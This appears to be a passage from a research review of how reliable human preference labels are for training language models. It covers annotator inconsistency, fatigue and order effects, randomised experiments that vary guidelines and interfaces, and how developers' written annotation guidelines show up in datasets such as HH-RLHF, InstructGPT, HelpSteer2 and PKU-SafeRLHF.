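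The cases that Ghafouri and colleagues classified may have the same weakness. They describe these cases as ratings given on different occasions. But after a participant's opening message, PRISM shows two answers from a single model side by side, and that screen is the most likely place for one model to give the same answer to the same prompt twice. Some of the differences in scores may also come from sliders that nobody moved. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at exactly 50, which is what the form records if the slider isn't moved. One participant thanked the model for its advice and scored two identical "You're welcome" replies 100 and 50. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, but she may have scored only one of the replies. The three scores for "Hello" cannot all come from one such screen, and an unmoved slider would explain only the 50.

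The classification is also partly circular. All 18 conflicts over greetings and other generic exchanges counted as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 over subjective, value-laden or task-based content did. Ghafouri and colleagues cite this pattern as support for their categories, although they had used the type of content to help assign them. Only four of the 44 items were value-laden. The researchers argue that people often lack real preferences on the value questions that matter most for AI, but the non-attitudes they found in PRISM concern greetings, thanks and plain facts. A lack of settled views on greetings matters little for a constitution.

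In the wider PRISM data, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers, so in the other 71 the participant may have had good reason to give different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting ratings on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 similar pairs. Since PRISM participants rarely saw the same answer twice, most of those pairs must be different answers to the same prompt, which participants were supposed to tell apart.

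### Similar requests in PluriHarms

PluriHarms has no identical items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test whether wording affects ratings. They found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. On those three, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

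That swing is hard to defend, but close variants in the final dataset, like these two requests, were probably written to differ in harm. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write eleven versions of each original request, graded from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. On average, annotators scored the first reactor request 15 points higher than the second, so many may have seen a real difference. A pair about finding security flaws in an app is better evidence of instability. Its average scores were almost equal (48 and 49), yet 22% of annotators scored the two requests more than 30 points apart. However, one version specifies that nobody will exploit the flaws, which some annotators might reasonably care about.

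The count of 240 inconsistent pairs is also too high by the researchers' own standards. For four of the seven pairs, they decided that one request was worse, for example because it described children abusing a cat more graphically. The 240 include about 106 cases in which annotators scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. The more careful analysis found 78 strongly inconsistent cases out of 673 (12%). In 47 of these, the scores for equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points, and in the other 31, the annotator scored the milder request more than 15 points higher.

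### Whether dropping inconsistent annotators changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked what happens if a developer drops the inconsistent annotators. For this they used another measure:

$$\mathrm{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_a^{\mathrm{rand}}(t)\big]}$$

The numerator is the variance of annotator *a*'s scores within a harm theme *t*, such as privacy or self-harm. The denominator is the average variance of equally large random samples of her scores. The calculation doesn't use repeated ratings of the same request. Requests within a theme differ in severity, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones looks less consistent than one who rates them all as equally harmful.

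The less consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient. But the scale's upper limit of 100 may produce part of this correlation. If a strict annotator scores five self-harm requests 100 each, her variance for that theme is zero and she looks perfectly consistent. A more lenient annotator who scores them 40, 55, 70, 80 and 90 is below the limit, so her scores can vary and she looks less consistent. Dividing by each person's overall variance corrects for annotators who use a narrow range everywhere, but not for those whose scores cluster at 100 only in certain themes.

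To see the effect on verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests. The paper reports that filtering changed 18.6% of verdicts, but 17 out of 150 is 11%. The higher figure seems to include the 11 verdicts that changed when panels came only from the *less* consistent half. Li and colleagues also chose many borderline cases, aiming for 64% of requests at the middle three of the eleven harm levels, where a small shift in scores can change the majority verdict. Verdicts would probably change less often in datasets with clearer cases.

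### From unstable scores to unstable choices

Most preference labels record a choice between two answers, and that choice can stay the same even when the annotator's scores for the answers change. An annotator might score two answers 80 and 60 in the morning, then 55 and 35 in the evening. Both scores fall by 25 points, but she still picks the same answer.

Random variation that affects each score independently matters more, though it changes choices less than the instability of the scores might suggest. Suppose each of an annotator's scores varies around its usual value with a standard deviation of 10 points. If she scored the same answer twice, the scores would differ by 15 points or more about 29% of the time. But if she usually scores one answer 20 points higher than another, she would pick the worse one only about 8% of the time. Close choices are much less stable. If the usual gap is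 5 points, she would pick the worse answer about 36% of the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the best direct test of whether annotators repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They kept their preference in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first rated one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had rated it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which the form also allowed.

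With only ten participants, the 68% figure is a rough estimate, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. Still, about a third of these participants' preferences changed within three days, even though they were judging answers to personal questions of their own. Crowdworkers judging answers to strangers' questions may well be less consistent.

Inconsistency in an annotator's repeated choices limits how many labels a constitution can predict, just as disagreement between annotators does. Excluding ties, even a perfect personal constitution would predict only 68% to 80% of a participant's labels, depending on how the participant's inconsistency is distributed across the pairs. If other annotators are similar, a constitution that reproduces 65% of labels may be closer to the achievable maximum than it seems.

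In the same study, researchers extracted criteria from the labels. A language model read ten labelled examples at a time and proposed reasons for the choices. The researchers merged these reasons into about a dozen features, such as whether an answer made unwarranted personal assumptions. Because "slightly better" choices had proved unreliable, they used only the "much better" ones, 291 of 821 usable judgments. The features predicted those choices 72.8% of the time, close to the rate at which people repeated them. But the features describe only people's strong preferences, and a reader could easily assume they describe all the labels.

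*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports a second retest of choices between two answers, with self-agreement of 0.73 after a week. This is weaker evidence because the retest had only five annotators and the paper gives few details of the procedure.

People can be more consistent on other questions about the same kind of material. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable, but the correlation between different annotators' overall ratings was only 0.47. Disagreement between annotators is therefore a poor indicator of how firmly each one holds a view.

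### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that statisticians could simply add parameters for unreliable people and difficult items to their existing models of noisy annotators. They reply that the four types need different treatment, since a developer should discard a non-attitude but might make a constructed preference usable by asking a better question. This seems right in principle, but it requires telling the types apart, and they concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data.

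Another objection is that the instability averages out. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected people's choices between ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, offers some support. It repeatedly split the labels into random halves, and the preferences estimated from each half matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that some inconsistency leans in one direction. Comparing random halves cannot test this, because a bias shared by all annotators would appear equally in both. The evidence for such a bias comes mainly from PluriHarms, where the upper limit of the rating scale may explain part of it.

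A simpler explanation for the conflicts is carelessness. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, that it varies with wording and content, and that demographic and psychological traits barely predict it. This counts against blaming a few bad annotators, but it does not rule out ordinary lapses, which everyone has. An attention check could easily miss an untouched slider, for example.

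They answer the objection about cost with an example budget. If five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items between the two ratings. That many repeats is enough to estimate consistency across a large team but not to judge one person. An annotator who gives the same answer 70% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats.

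They argue that safety training and personalisation still rely on human feedback, in reply to those who expect it to matter less as models learn from answers that computers can check. They leave open how common these problems are in other datasets and whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Fatigue and the order of the work

Annotators may also change their answers because their attention or emotional condition changes during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call a sustained change of this kind a rater state shift, and a rater state confound if it alters the labels. They suggest it could happen when the same workers alternate between labelling disturbing material and comparing answers, or when the comparisons are themselves distressing. If strained annotators favour answers that acknowledge feelings early and validate them strongly, a reward model could learn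 that style and the assistant could exaggerate it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis with five testable predictions but no annotator data. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and much less from people who compare answers. Their proposed pilot would look for the validating style in publicly available models. Finding it would not show that strain was the cause, since annotators may like validation even when rested, or may be following a guideline that favors it. A better test would have the same annotators compare the same pairs under different conditions.

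Researchers have measured order effects more directly, though mostly on tasks where people label one item at a time. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) found in three datasets that the previous item affected the next label or score. A poor item could push the next score up or down. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues) also found that annotators' judgments changed with the order of the items. An annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) said that after several very subjective texts in a row, she became more alert to objectivity and gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores.

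The order of the questions also affects the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators judged tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They called 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, but 33.8% when the questions came in a particular order. It adds that opinion questions are more prone to such effects than factual ones, which is a concern for labels about values.

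Shuffling the items separately for each annotator turns most of these order effects into noise. It does not remove changes in how annotators rate over the course of a session, because every annotator still rates some items late in the session.

The evidence on whether faster labels are worse is mixed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and all three gave the same label in increasingly long runs, which could mean they were paying less attention. But tweets they agreed on had taken about as long to label as tweets they disagreed on, so speed alone did not identify bad labels.

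In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, partly by whether they found them annoying. On 80 hidden repeats each, one kept her label 61 times and the other 67 times. The paper found little drift within a batch of work. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers stayed flat within each of two batches done on different days but rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between them, so a developer who checked only for tiredness at the end of a session would have missed the change.

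Some changes in annotators' answers may be improvements. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence before and after a long annotation project. Their agreement with their earlier labels was 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and they had become faster. Experts agreed with themselves more than non-experts did (0.51 against 0.39). The paper points out that perfect self-agreement would have meant nobody had learned anything. An annotator who now notices false claims she used to miss would score lower on consistency because her judgment had improved.

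Hardly any of this work measures fatigue in people choosing between two answers. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour for such choices, but does not explain how the study measured quality. Fatigue probably affects preference labels, since it affects many other kinds of judgment, but nobody has established by how much.

### How a shortcut becomes a principle

A tired annotator still has to choose between the answers in each pair, and she can rely on an easy cue to do it. A language model that sees only the answers and her choices will probably describe that cue as a good quality in an answer.

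| Shortcut | Effect on the labels | Principle a language model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer answer | Longer answers win, especially where claims are hard to check | "Select the more thorough answer" |
| Pick the answer with headings and lists | Formatted answers win, whatever they contain | "Select the clearer, better organised answer" |
| Read only the opening lines | Answers with a direct first sentence win, even if the rest is wrong | "Select the answer that gets to the point" |
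| Keep clicking the same side | Noise if the sides are shuffled; otherwise the model usually shown there wins | A description of that model's style |

A rested annotator could sincerely hold any of the first three principles, so we cannot tell from their wording where they came from. The time of each label can help. Suppose someone labels 100 pairs an hour for four hours, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in half of them. For three hours she picks the accurate answer 90% of the time and ignores length. In the fourth she always picks the longer answer. Over the whole session, "select the accurate answer" matches 80% of her labels and "select the longer answer" matches 62.5%, which is high enough for the length rule to seem a plausible principle in a constitution. But the length rule matches only 50% of her labels in each of the first three hours, and 100% in the fourth.

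Repeating some pairs would reveal this only if the developer showed them at the right times. If she saw a pair twice in the last hour, she would give the same answer both times and pass a consistency filter with a perfect score. If she saw it once in the first hour and once in the last, she would give the same answer about half the time. Someone with no preferences at all would be expected to have the same rate, even though she followed a clear rule in the first hour and a different one in the last.

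## Experiments that change the instructions or the interface

Showing an annotator the same pair twice tests only whether her choice is stable. To test what would change it, researchers randomly assign annotators to different instructions or interfaces and have every group label the same items. Because the assignment is random, a systematic difference between the groups' labels must come from the instructions or the interface.

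### From the instructions into the data

Early evidence came from datasets that test language understanding, for which crowdworkers write questions instead of choosing between answers. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, compared the example questions in the instructions for 14 such datasets with the questions crowdworkers then wrote. On average, 73% of the examples in a set of instructions shared one word pattern, and about 60% of the collected questions had the same pattern. In some datasets, the pattern was more common in the collected questions than in the examples. In Quoref, a dataset about who or what a passage refers to, 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the collected questions asked for a name in a form like "What is the name of".

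Some of this similarity would occur even if the examples had no influence. In one part of the dataset MC-TACO, every example used "how long" and so did 88% of the questions, but that part is about how long events last. Parmar and colleagues therefore also collected questions for MC-TACO and Quoref with no examples in the instructions. The usual pattern was much less common in these questions, which is good evidence that the examples had caused much of the similarity.

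Preference annotators choose between existing answers, so they cannot copy a phrase from an example in the instructions, but they could still learn from the example what to look for. Anthropic's dog and cat example criticises an invented statistic, and an annotator who has read it may start noticing statistics in answers on other topics, such as tax or football.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested whole guidelines in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

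| What the annotators saw | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a detailed guideline | 94% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

Changing the question had little effect on agreement unless a detailed guideline came with it. Without one, annotators apparently used their own views, even though they were told to apply criteria. The second group's labels look the best of the three by the measures developers usually watch, because the annotators agree and a constitution extracted from their labels would probably score well in a reconstruction test. But annotators were assigned to groups at random, so the second group is unlikely to have held more uniform views about hate speech than the others,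 and its agreement came from the guideline.

### Steering choices in a delivery game

In that experiment, nobody knew what each annotator thought of the posts. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by teaching every annotator the same goals. The annotators learned a game in which a van crosses a grid to a destination. Arriving earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, each move loses 1 (2 on brick), and a coin earns 1. The annotators then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

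The researchers considered two rules that people might use to choose between paths. One is total reward, the points collected along the path. The other is regret, the points that the path has thrown away compared with perfect play:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_T)\big]$$

Here σ is a path from square *s*₀ to square *s*_T, *R*(σ) is its total reward, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most a perfect player could still earn from square *s*. Either rule can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, with regret counted negatively.

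Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination. Path *A* goes three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin on its last square, while path *B* goes three moves towards the destination. *A* is better by total reward, with −2 to *B*'s −3. But *A* is now eight moves from the destination and can finish with at most 40 points (−2 + 50 − 8), while *B* can finish with 45 (−3 + 50 − 2), the best possible result. *B* is therefore better by regret, with 0 to *A*'s 5.

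An algorithm that learns from choices has to assume some such rule, and researchers usually look for one that fits people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the rule, in three ways:

- They displayed each path's total reward or regret on the screen, without telling annotators to use it.
- They trained annotators to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked which path scored higher on it.
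- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for total reward) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

One follow-up trained people in the delivery game and tested them in a space game with different points. Another added tunnels that move the van to a random place. With these tunnels, regret can differ from a third rule based on the expected final score. The table shows the share of labels that each rule predicted correctly.

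| What changed | Rule promoted | People (changed group / control) | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Total reward | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Total reward | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Total reward | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
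| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Total reward | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, with tunnels | Expected final score | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

After people were shown the numbers or trained, about three-quarters of their labels matched the rule the researchers had picked. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only for total reward. In the game with tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to move choices towards the expected final score. It did not significantly do so, but a separate statistical test showed that it moved them towards regret. Rewording a question may therefore change labels in ways the developer did not intend.

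The effect sizes are less certain than the table suggests. The statistical tests treat every label as independent, but each group in the question experiment had only nine people, who gave about 48 labels each. If labels from the same person correlate at even 0.05, the margin of error on the ten-point gain is about 12 points. The researchers also removed people who failed comprehension or attention checks, 19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment, they removed nine of the 19 control annotators but only one of the 11 who had learned regret, so those two groups may no longer be comparable. In the experiment that showed the numbers on screen, the groups also judged different mixes of pairs. Pairs in which one path ended early made up 46% of the labels in the total-reward group and 21% in the control group, and many of these pairs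 were presumably easy. Still, these problems alone are unlikely to explain the gains of more than 20 points seen with both the display and the training.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the trained annotators how often they had agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those taught regret averaged 6.3 and those taught total reward averaged 4.2, yet both groups' labels fitted their rule equally well. In the space game, the labels fitted total reward better than regret (86% against 73%), although people agreed with total reward less (4.8 against 6.6) and found regret harder to work out. How closely labels follow an instruction is therefore a poor guide to how far annotators endorse it, and may depend more on how easy the instruction is to apply.

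Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this influence as useful because it changes only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. In most of the experiments, rewards learned from the steered labels more often led to near-perfect driving. The researchers attribute the main exception, training in total reward, to having too few pairs in which one path ended early. The influence would be less useful to someone extracting principles from the same labels, because one group's labels would yield something like "select the path with more points so far" and another's "select the path that leaves the van better placed", though all the annotators had learned the same goals.

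Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the rules diverge when people judge sequences of decisions, as they do in the game, whereas most language model training compares single answers. The percentages therefore do not carry over to chat data, but it is probably still possible to steer people's choices there without changing their goals.

### Screens, scales and ties

Labels can also change when the written definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, 917 annotators were randomly assigned to one of five screen layouts and judged 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All of them could consult the same definitions. Annotators who saw both options on a single screen called 51.6% of tweets offensive and 26.8% hateful. Those who judged all their tweets for offensive language first called 59.0% offensive, and those who began with hate speech called 33.5% hateful.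 The single screen needs the fewest clicks and, according to the paper, is probably the most common layout in practice. Models trained on single-screen labels were the least accurate at predicting offensive language across all five sets of labels, but the most accurate at predicting hate speech when tested on single-screen labels.

Whether annotators score answers or compare them may have a larger effect. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had people rate single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same answers. The ratings and the direct choices gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons. That figure exaggerates the effect of the format, because it counts a tie in one format and a choice in the other as a disagreement. Many answers got the top score of 7, which makes ties likely, and people also often disagree within a single format.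 But the paper also describes a case in which annotators rated the denser answer higher, then chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together. A constitution extracted from the ratings might contain a rule about detail, while one extracted from the choices might contain a rule about accuracy instead.

The format also affected which model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices and another on its ratings, then used each to pick a language model's best answers. When people judged the results by direct choice, the answers picked by the choice-trained model led the unaided language model's by 11.2 points, and those picked by the ratings-trained model led by 5.3. When people judged by ratings, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

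Ties depend on both the person and the instructions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some experts comparing items for aesthetic quality recorded no ties, while another recorded ties in 25.7% of comparisons. In the delivery game, annotators without special training answered "can't tell" on 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 9 after training in regret and 3 after training in total reward. The researchers discarded these answers before analysing the labels. A guideline with a precise rule can turn indifference into a preference label by giving people an answer where they would otherwise have none.

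### A different value or a different question

A guideline could change a label by changing what the annotator values or by changing which question she thinks she is answering. Surveys show how easily the second can happen. *Annotation Sensitivity* recounts that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them.

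*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two questions that developers often treat as one: whether an item breaks a rule, and whether it has the features the rule prohibits. The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and a policy for online comments. Some annotators saw the rule and judged whether an item broke it. Others only said whether each of three features was present, such as high sugar content in a meal, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. With 2,000 items per rule and 20 annotators per item in each group, the share of annotators finding a violation differed by an average of 10 to 20 percentage points, and was usually higher in the factual group. The gap remained when the factual group was also told what the items were for, for example that the clothes were for an office or school.

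Part of this gap may be arithmetic, because three factual questions give an annotator three chances to say "yes". If she wrongly sees each feature 10% of the time, independently, she will produce a false violation 27% of the time. But people judging violations were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features, although they reported them after giving their verdict and may have chosen features to match it. This result is a reason for caution about executors that check extracted principles one at a time and count the votes, because annotators may consider exactly those features and still reach a different overall judgment.

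Telling annotators what their labels are for can also change how they label. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. In five experiments, people who believed that their choices would train an AI insisted more on fair offers, even when they could not benefit from the training. The change persisted in a later session, after the researchers had told them that their choices no longer trained anything. This makes it less likely that they were answering a question about how an AI should behave instead of deciding whether to accept the offer.

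Treiman and colleagues interpret the persistence as a habit. Kool adds, in WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Of the evidence here, this experiment comes closest to showing that an instruction can change more than the question people are answering, but it does not establish whether anyone's values changed.

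New information can change a label even when the annotator's values and the question stay the same. For example, an annotator who values accuracy may reverse her choice after looking up a claim and finding it false. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs. Labels made from the conversation and the two answers alone improved a reward model by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and notes on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and language models raised it to 3.2. Annotators received the guidelines and notes together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the guidelines.

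### A guideline trial for extracted principles

No published study appears to have randomly varied the guideline given to human annotators, extracted principles from each group's preference labels and compared those principles. Nor does any study seem to have randomly assigned some annotators to say which answer they prefer and others to say which would be better for people. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the guidelines given to a language model that scored answers. Adding detailed guidelines slightly lowered the benchmark results of assistants trained on those scores, from 41.2 to 40.3. The researchers did not extract principles, and a language model may not respond to a guideline as a person would.

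Existing data cannot easily fill the gap. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat the collection of preference labels as a kind of survey, found that developers disclose too little about it for outsiders to evaluate the results properly. Independent researchers could still write their own guidelines and run a trial with four groups, all labelling the same pairs:

| Group | Instruction |
|---|---|
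| Own opinion | Choose by personal opinion alone, as in the Community Alignment instructions from Zhang and colleagues |
| Caution | Follow a guideline that favours answers admitting uncertainty |
| Confidence | Follow a guideline of the same length that favours clear, definite answers |
| People in general | Choose the answer that would be better for most people |

The pairs should separate caution from length and accuracy, so that some cautious answers are short and some confident ones are right. Annotators within each group should see different worked examples, as Parmar and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, a quirk of one example could look like an effect of the guideline. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even people who misunderstood the guideline. Dropping them would repeat the problem in the delivery game, where one group lost far more people than another.

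The trial would need more people than most of these experiments had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in how often the cautious answer wins, each group needs about 1,560 independent labels. If each annotator labels 50 pairs and labels from the same annotator correlate at 0.05, each group needs about 5,400 labels from 108 people.

The same language model would then extract a constitution from each group's labels, without knowing which guideline the group had seen. Comparing the wording would not be enough, since two samples from a single group can also yield different principles. A better test is whether each constitution predicts its own group's labels better than the other group's. With *A*₁₂ as the accuracy of group 1's constitution on labels that group 2 gave to new pairs, the guideline's effect is

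$$G = \frac{A_{11} + A_{22}}{2} - \frac{A_{12} + A_{21}}{2}$$

If constitutions score 68% on their own group and 61% on the other, *G* is 7 points. To see how large *G* could be by chance, the researchers would shuffle annotators between the two groups many times, extract new constitutions each time and recalculate *G*.

A second session could help to separate annotators' values from the effect of the question they were asked. Everyone would judge new pairs under the own-opinion instruction and say how much they agreed with their earlier guideline. If the groups' choices converged, the guideline had mostly changed the question annotators were answering. If the choices still differed, it had changed what annotators preferred or left them with a habit. A further session some weeks later might show whether the difference faded.

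Annotators could also record which part of the guideline they are using. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that ordinary annotation loses this link between label and guideline, and warns that people may decide on a label first and then find a clause to fit it. Annotators should therefore mark the clause before they choose a label. Asking them afterwards whether the guideline influenced them would be risky, because annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) failed to notice when researchers had swapped their recorded choices.

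If the rule "select the answer that admits uncertainty" appeared only in the caution group's constitution, the guideline would be the likely source. If it appeared in all four groups' constitutions, including that of the group told to reward confidence, the guidelines would be a much less likely source. The rule could still come from something the groups shared, such as the people hired, the answers shown or the language model that wrote the rules.

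## Written guidelines and annotators' working conditions

Until someone runs such a trial, the best substitute is to check how closely the labels follow the instructions developers gave their annotators. Developers have published at least part of these instructions for several datasets, and some also describe how they checked and paid for the work.

### What four developers asked for

When OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators labeled training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In the final evaluations, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers left for later work the question of when the model should refuse a request.

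Suppose a user asks for a convincing phishing email, and one answer provides it and the other is a refusal. An annotator following the training rule would pick the first answer, but under the evaluation rule she would usually pick the second. Some annotators did both the training labeling and the evaluation. Even if their values hadn't changed in between, a constitution extracted from their training labels might include "select the answer that does what the user asks, even if it could cause harm", while one extracted from their evaluations might include the opposite.

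The excerpt printed in the paper comes from the evaluation guideline, which says that for most tasks "being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful". The training labels were made under the opposite priority, so anyone who used the excerpt to interpret them would misread them. In hard cases, the guideline tells the annotator to choose the more helpful answer if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the task is not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. If she is still unsure, she should ask which answer she would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". That question is about good customer service, which is narrower than what she values.

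Anthropic left its HH-RLHF crowdworkers largely to "their own intuitions", though it also gave them the longer instructions with the dog and cat example. Partway through the project, Bai and colleagues used Slack to suggest that their regular workers ask the model nonsense questions, such as why machine screws matter when cooking pasta, hoping it would learn to contradict the user. They also suggested that workers "view factual inaccuracy as harmful". For workers who followed this advice, "harmful" covered ordinary mistakes as well as dangerous or abusive answers.

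For HelpSteer2, Nvidia asked annotators for five separate scores, including one for an answer's length, "verbosity". During the work, Nvidia and Scale AI settled points that the guidelines had left open, such as "how helpfulness should be evaluated if prompt instructions are unclear".

The PKU-SafeRLHF procedure gave annotators the least discretion over safety labels. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) that annotators checked each answer against 19 categories of harm. An answer counted as safe only if it was "risk-neutral" in all of them. If annotators judged one answer safe and the other unsafe, they had to rank the safe one higher on safety. They ranked helpfulness separately, by quality, clarity and relevance.

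### Where the labels follow the guideline

The table sets parts of these guidelines beside patterns in the same data. The win rates come from the audit by Movva and colleagues.

| Dataset | What the developer asked for | What the data show | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Rank safe answers above unsafe ones | Fulfilling a harmful request costs 34 points | Yes |
| HH-RLHF | The assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests | Engaging with a violent or illegal request costs 14 points | Yes, though somebody reversed the red-teaming labels |
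| HH-RLHF | No "unnecessary chatter" | A flippant joke in place of advice makes an answer less likely to win | Yes |
| HH-RLHF | The assistant should be "appropriately humble" | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting costs 14 points | Unclear |
| HH-RLHF | Treat web links with "great suspicion" | Annotators often preferred answers with dead links | No |
| HelpSteer2 | Score verbosity separately from helpfulness | The two scores hardly correlate (0.06) | Yes |
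| InstructGPT | Reward "epistemic humility" | The trained model hedged on simple questions | Probably |

Ouyang and colleagues suggest the explanation in the last row. InstructGPT sometimes answered a simple question by saying that there was no single answer, even when one was fairly clear. They suspect that annotators, who were asked to reward humility, also rewarded hedging, and that the reward model learned this. They did not test the idea by changing the instruction. If they are right, a principle such as "select the answer that acknowledges uncertainty" would fit the labels well but would come from OpenAI's written instruction.

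A match between an extracted principle and a written guideline is weak evidence of where the principle came from, because annotators may have agreed with the guideline before they read it. Most people, for example, would probably prefer an answer without idle chatter whether or not a guideline told them to. A mismatch is more informative, because a preference that runs against an instruction is unlikely to come from it.

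The dead links are the clearest mismatch between the instructions and the labels, but they are unlikely to reflect a value, since nobody wants a link that leads nowhere. The warning about them was on a separate page of longer instructions, which some workers may never have opened, and testing a link takes time. That page also asked workers to check facts, although Bai and colleagues write that they did not expect much fact-checking. A language model might extract the rule "select the answer that cites a source" from these labels, but the rule would describe what misled the annotators. The penalty for uncertainty is harder to interpret because the feature combines admitting uncertainty, which the instructions praised, with deflecting the question, which they criticised. Its 14 points could therefore include both a match and a mismatch with the instructions.

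In HelpSteer2, verbosity correlated only weakly with helpfulness, whereas annotators in many other datasets preferred longer answers. The separate verbosity scale cannot fully explain this, because the dataset's predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023), also had one and the correlation there was 0.26. The answers had changed too, and HelpSteer2's were on average three times as long. Correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.94 in HelpSteer2. Annotators may have thought that a helpful answer is above all a correct one, or they may have decided on one score and entered it twice. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation because nearly all the answers were coherent, which left factual accuracy to distinguish them.

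### Consensus, conflict and indifference

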